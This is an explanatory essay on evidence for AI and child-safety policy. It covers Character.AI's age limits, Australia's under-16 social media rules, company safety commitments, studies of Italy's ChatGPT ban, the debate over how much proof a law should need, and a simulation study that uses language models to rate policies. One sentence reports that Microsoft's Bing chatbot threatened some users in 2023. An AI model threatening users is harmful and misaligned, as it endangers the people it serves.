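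Lawsuits led one major product to adopt age limits before any law required them. Nolan (2025) reports that in October 2025, after several suits accused it of endangering children, Character.AI, a popular service with millions of user-made characters, announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s and introduce a new system for checking ages. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of the service's young users, describes enforcement of the age restrictions as weak and notes that users could easily sign up with a false age. The evidence that young people still got in is anecdotal, so the share of minors who lost access is unknown.

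Some people who lose access lose something they value. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes users who supported blocking sexual content for teenagers but objected to a complete ban, because many teenagers used the chatbots for comfort or creative writing. These accounts do not show whether the comfort helped the teenagers in the long run.

The best figures on what happens after an age limit is introduced come from social media. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required some platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Its regulator, eSafety, has assessed that the rule applies to ten large platforms. For *Early days, early insights* (2026), eSafety surveyed families before the law took effect and about three months after.

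| | Before | After three months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children aged 10–15 with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children using Pinterest, which is not restricted | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Parents unaware that their child had recently used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The number of children with accounts fell by about a fifth. Half of those who kept an account said one reason was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37% had listed their age as 16 or above. Fewer used a VPN or got help from a parent, perhaps because they didn't need to. Children also used messaging services and online games more often, possibly in place of these platforms. Most reported little or no change in their wellbeing.

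A large change in wellbeing was unlikely after only three months, when many children still had their accounts and 65% thought the law had made no difference to them. The results are therefore stronger evidence about enforcement than about whether keeping children off social media is good for them. The increase in parents unaware of their children's use is a concern with chatbots too, because a child who uses a product secretly is less likely to tell a parent when something goes wrong.

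Age checks can also fail when users are allowed to retake them. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) reports that some platforms let under-16s repeat the same check until they passed. A supplier's advertised accuracy of 90% may apply only to the first try. If a check wrongly passes a 14-year-old 10% of the time and each try is independent, a 14-year-old who gets five tries has a 41% chance of passing (1 − 0.9⁵).

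Parental controls work only if a parent knows about the product and sets them up. In January 2024, the head of Snapchat's parent company told US senators that about 400,000 of the app's roughly 20 million teenage users in the United States, or 2%, had accounts linked to a parent's. Adam's Law partly avoids this problem, because the strict settings stay on if no parent links an account. But with low uptake, few parents could receive a warning about their child.

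Parents may also be monitoring the wrong products. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared posts in parenting and teenage forums on Reddit. Among posts that named an AI platform, 62% of the 996 by teenagers mentioned Character.AI, compared with 40% of the 62 by parents. This is only weak evidence, because people who post on Reddit are not typical and the sample of parents' posts is small. Saha and colleagues also cite earlier work which argued that restrictive controls undermine young people's autonomy and trust, so parents who read every conversation may learn less than parents whose children are willing to talk to them.

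Australia's separate codes for chatbots require companion products either to stop producing sexually explicit and other unsuitable material for children or to check users' ages. eSafety questioned four companion services and found that two, Nomi and Chub AI, had no dedicated safety staff or moderators. Digital Policy Alert's *Australia* reports that Chub AI responded by blocking all Australian users. The block protects Australian children only if they don't use a VPN or move to a similar service, and nobody has published figures on either.

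### Whether companies keep their promises

Companies have also made voluntary commitments. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies agreed to eight requests from the White House, such as having outsiders test their models and protecting the models' parameters from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For protecting parameters, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero there.

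A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would get one. But a company can earn full marks for testing by publishing a thorough report and still release a model that hurts people.

Many companies have since published safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they will test for and how they will respond. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with such a framework in November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Lily Stelling and colleagues graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The scores measure the quality of the promises, not whether the companies kept them.

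The EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. The AI Act's duties apply to developers whether or not they sign the code, but following it is one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, developers of the most capable models commit to assessing severe risks, arranging outside evaluations and reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

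The public knows little about how well signatories comply with the code. The European Commission could not fine developers of these models until August 2026, and it does not appear to have published an assessment of each signatory's compliance. Much of the relevant material goes to the AI Office and is not made public. Signing is therefore evidence that a developer intends to follow the code, but not that it does.

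Even full compliance would not show that the code had reduced harm, because a developer could file a complete risk assessment and then release exactly the model it would have released anyway. To show an effect, researchers would need to find cases where an assessment led a developer to delay a model, add a safeguard or fix a fault, and then measure what users did with the changed model.

### Bans as natural experiments

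A sudden ban gives researchers a chance to measure effects, because it changes one group's access while leaving a similar group alone. Comparing people before and after is not enough. Italy's ban on ChatGPT lasted for about four weeks in April 2023, which included Easter, so Italians would have worked less in any case. Researchers deal with this by subtracting the change in a country without a ban:

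effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before).

If programmers' output falls from 100 to 80 in Italy and from 100 to 90 in France, the estimated effect of the ban is Italy's change minus France's, or −10. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the ban, output would have changed by the same amount in both countries. Researchers can check whether output in the two countries moved together before the ban, but not whether it would have continued to do so without it. For example, 25 April is a public holiday in Italy but not in France, and a careless researcher would attribute the lost day of work to the ban.

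*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which also found the jump in searches for VPNs, applied this method to more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Output in Italy fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. When the researchers later extended the work to more than 36,000 users, they instead found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. *Beyond Code*, which followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal, estimated that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4%, knowledge sharing by 9.6% and skill acquisition by 8.4%. The studies used different samples and measures, so they don't give a single estimate of the ban's effect on productivity.

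Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that during the ban, share returns were about 9% lower for Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI than for less exposed ones. This gap reflects investors' expectations, which may have been too pessimistic.

All of these studies measure the losses the ban caused or how people got round it. The Italian regulator imposed the ban because it believed that OpenAI was processing personal data without a legal basis and wasn't checking children's ages, but none of the studies measured whether fewer people's data leaked or fewer children saw unsuitable answers. Before restoring the service, OpenAI responded to the ban by giving users a way to object to the use of their data for training and by asking Italians to confirm their age. Users only had to declare their age, which is now insufficient in the view of Australia's regulator and under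 California's draft rules.

School bans could provide a better test, since schools already measure learning. Education Week reported in September 2026 that New York City was banning generative AI for elementary and middle school students and that Los Angeles was suspending its use by all students. Neither district appears to have announced an evaluation. New York also blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January 2023 and lifted the block four months later, apparently without a controlled study of the effects.

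New York's new ban would be fairly easy to study because high schools are exempt. Researchers could compare the change in younger pupils' results with the change in older pupils' results, then make the same comparison in a city without a ban. In Los Angeles, they would have to compare the district with others. Researchers in both cities should also ask pupils what they use at home, because a ban may mainly move homework help from school laptops to private phones. The districts would need to collect some of this information about the period before the bans, which gets harder every month.

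### How much proof a law should need

Some researchers and politicians want governments to wait because there is so little evidence on outcomes. When California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from AI in 2024, he argued that rules should be based on empirical evidence. Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued the same year that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting a policy that commits them heavily. The investor Martin Casado wanted regulators to first establish what dangers AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Their caution is reasonable, because a mistaken rule can deprive people of a useful product and may be hard to repeal.

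Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that waiting for evidence before regulating can keep that evidence from emerging, because companies hold much of the information and have little reason to publish it. After its Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other developers could not learn from it. A government that acts only on proven harms will also neglect those that are harder to measure. Casper and colleagues compare the demand for more proof with the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s. They also point out that five of the Bommasani paper's 17 authors had ties to technology companies that the paper did not disclose.

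Casper and colleagues' comparison with tobacco explains why some companies might want delay, but it doesn't show that a particular request for evidence is wrong. Their distinction between substantive and process rules is more useful. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process rules cover how developers work, such as requirements to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. They argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules and count nine that the EU had fully adopted by February 2025. The UK had adopted one, the creation of a government institute that studies AI risks.

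The two sides agree more than they appear to, since Bommasani and colleagues also supported incident reporting and asked for high standards only where a policy is highly committal. They still disagree about how burdensome process rules are. Casper and colleagues see some unnecessary paperwork as the main downside and consider it practically negligible. Critics expect the rules to burden developers and lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if the resulting information persuades a democracy to regulate further, the system is working as it should.

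A process rule produces useful evidence only if lawmakers decide in advance what question the data should answer. California's SB 243, for example, requires an annual report, but the report will give a count of referrals that nobody can interpret.

Adam's Law also oddly schedules its one-hour limit before the audits that could help show whether the limit works. The limit starts in July 2027, with little evidence for choosing one hour, and the audits come up to 18 months later. Acting early was defensible, because some children would have been harmed while the state waited for proof. But California could have had companies introduce the limit for half of their young users a few months before the rest, which would have created a comparison group with little downside.

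### Simulating policies before adopting them

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, tried to compare policies without waiting for anyone to adopt them. They studied political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism as harms from the use of generative AI in the media. For each harm, they took three short stories by GPT-4, set about five years in the future, and a list of measures suggested by members of the public. A language model rewrote each story as if some of the measures were in force. A model then rated both versions from 1 to 5 for how severe the harm was and how many people it affected.

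The method gives each set of measures a score,

F = α × M − β × C + γ × D,

where M is the fall in the ratings, C is the cost and D is the level of public support. The weights α, β and γ express how much a policymaker cares about each. In calculating M, severity counts for 65% and the number of people for 35%. If severity falls by 1 point and the number of people by 2, M is 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 = 1.35, before the adjustment that puts all three parts on the same scale.

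For political manipulation alone, there were 31 possible measures, which can be combined in about 2 billion ways. Barnett and colleagues searched these combinations with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random combinations, keeps the better ones more often, mixes them and occasionally makes random changes. It finds good combinations, but not necessarily the best. The results below are averages over the three harms.

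| What the search took into account | Measures chosen | Fall in rated severity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm, cost and public support equally | 1 | 1.28 |
| Harm and cost equally | 3 | 1.67 |
| Harm only | 11 | 1.76 |

Going from three measures to 11 barely improved the ratings. When the search ignored cost, two thirds of the runs included at least one measure that the researchers had judged legally or technically impossible. One such measure was having social media companies label AI-generated posts, which some governments now expect platforms to attempt. The four researchers estimated the costs themselves, and they recommend that policymakers use a panel of experts instead.

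The model's severity ratings correlated well with the average ratings of human readers (0.79, where 1 is perfect). But both the model and the readers were rating stories, so the data reflect "perceived harm mitigation, not actual harm mitigation", as Barnett and colleagues put it. A language model asked to imagine a world with a policy in force may well write that companies obeyed the policy and that it helped, whatever would have happened in reality. Measuring real outcomes can surprise the policy's designers. For example, half of the Australian children who kept their accounts reported that no platform had asked their age.

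The simulation is more useful for showing how priorities affect the choice of policies and for drawing up a shortlist. One run costs $60 to $180 and takes a couple of days. Barnett and colleagues intend it to be used before more expensive evaluations, such as randomised trials.
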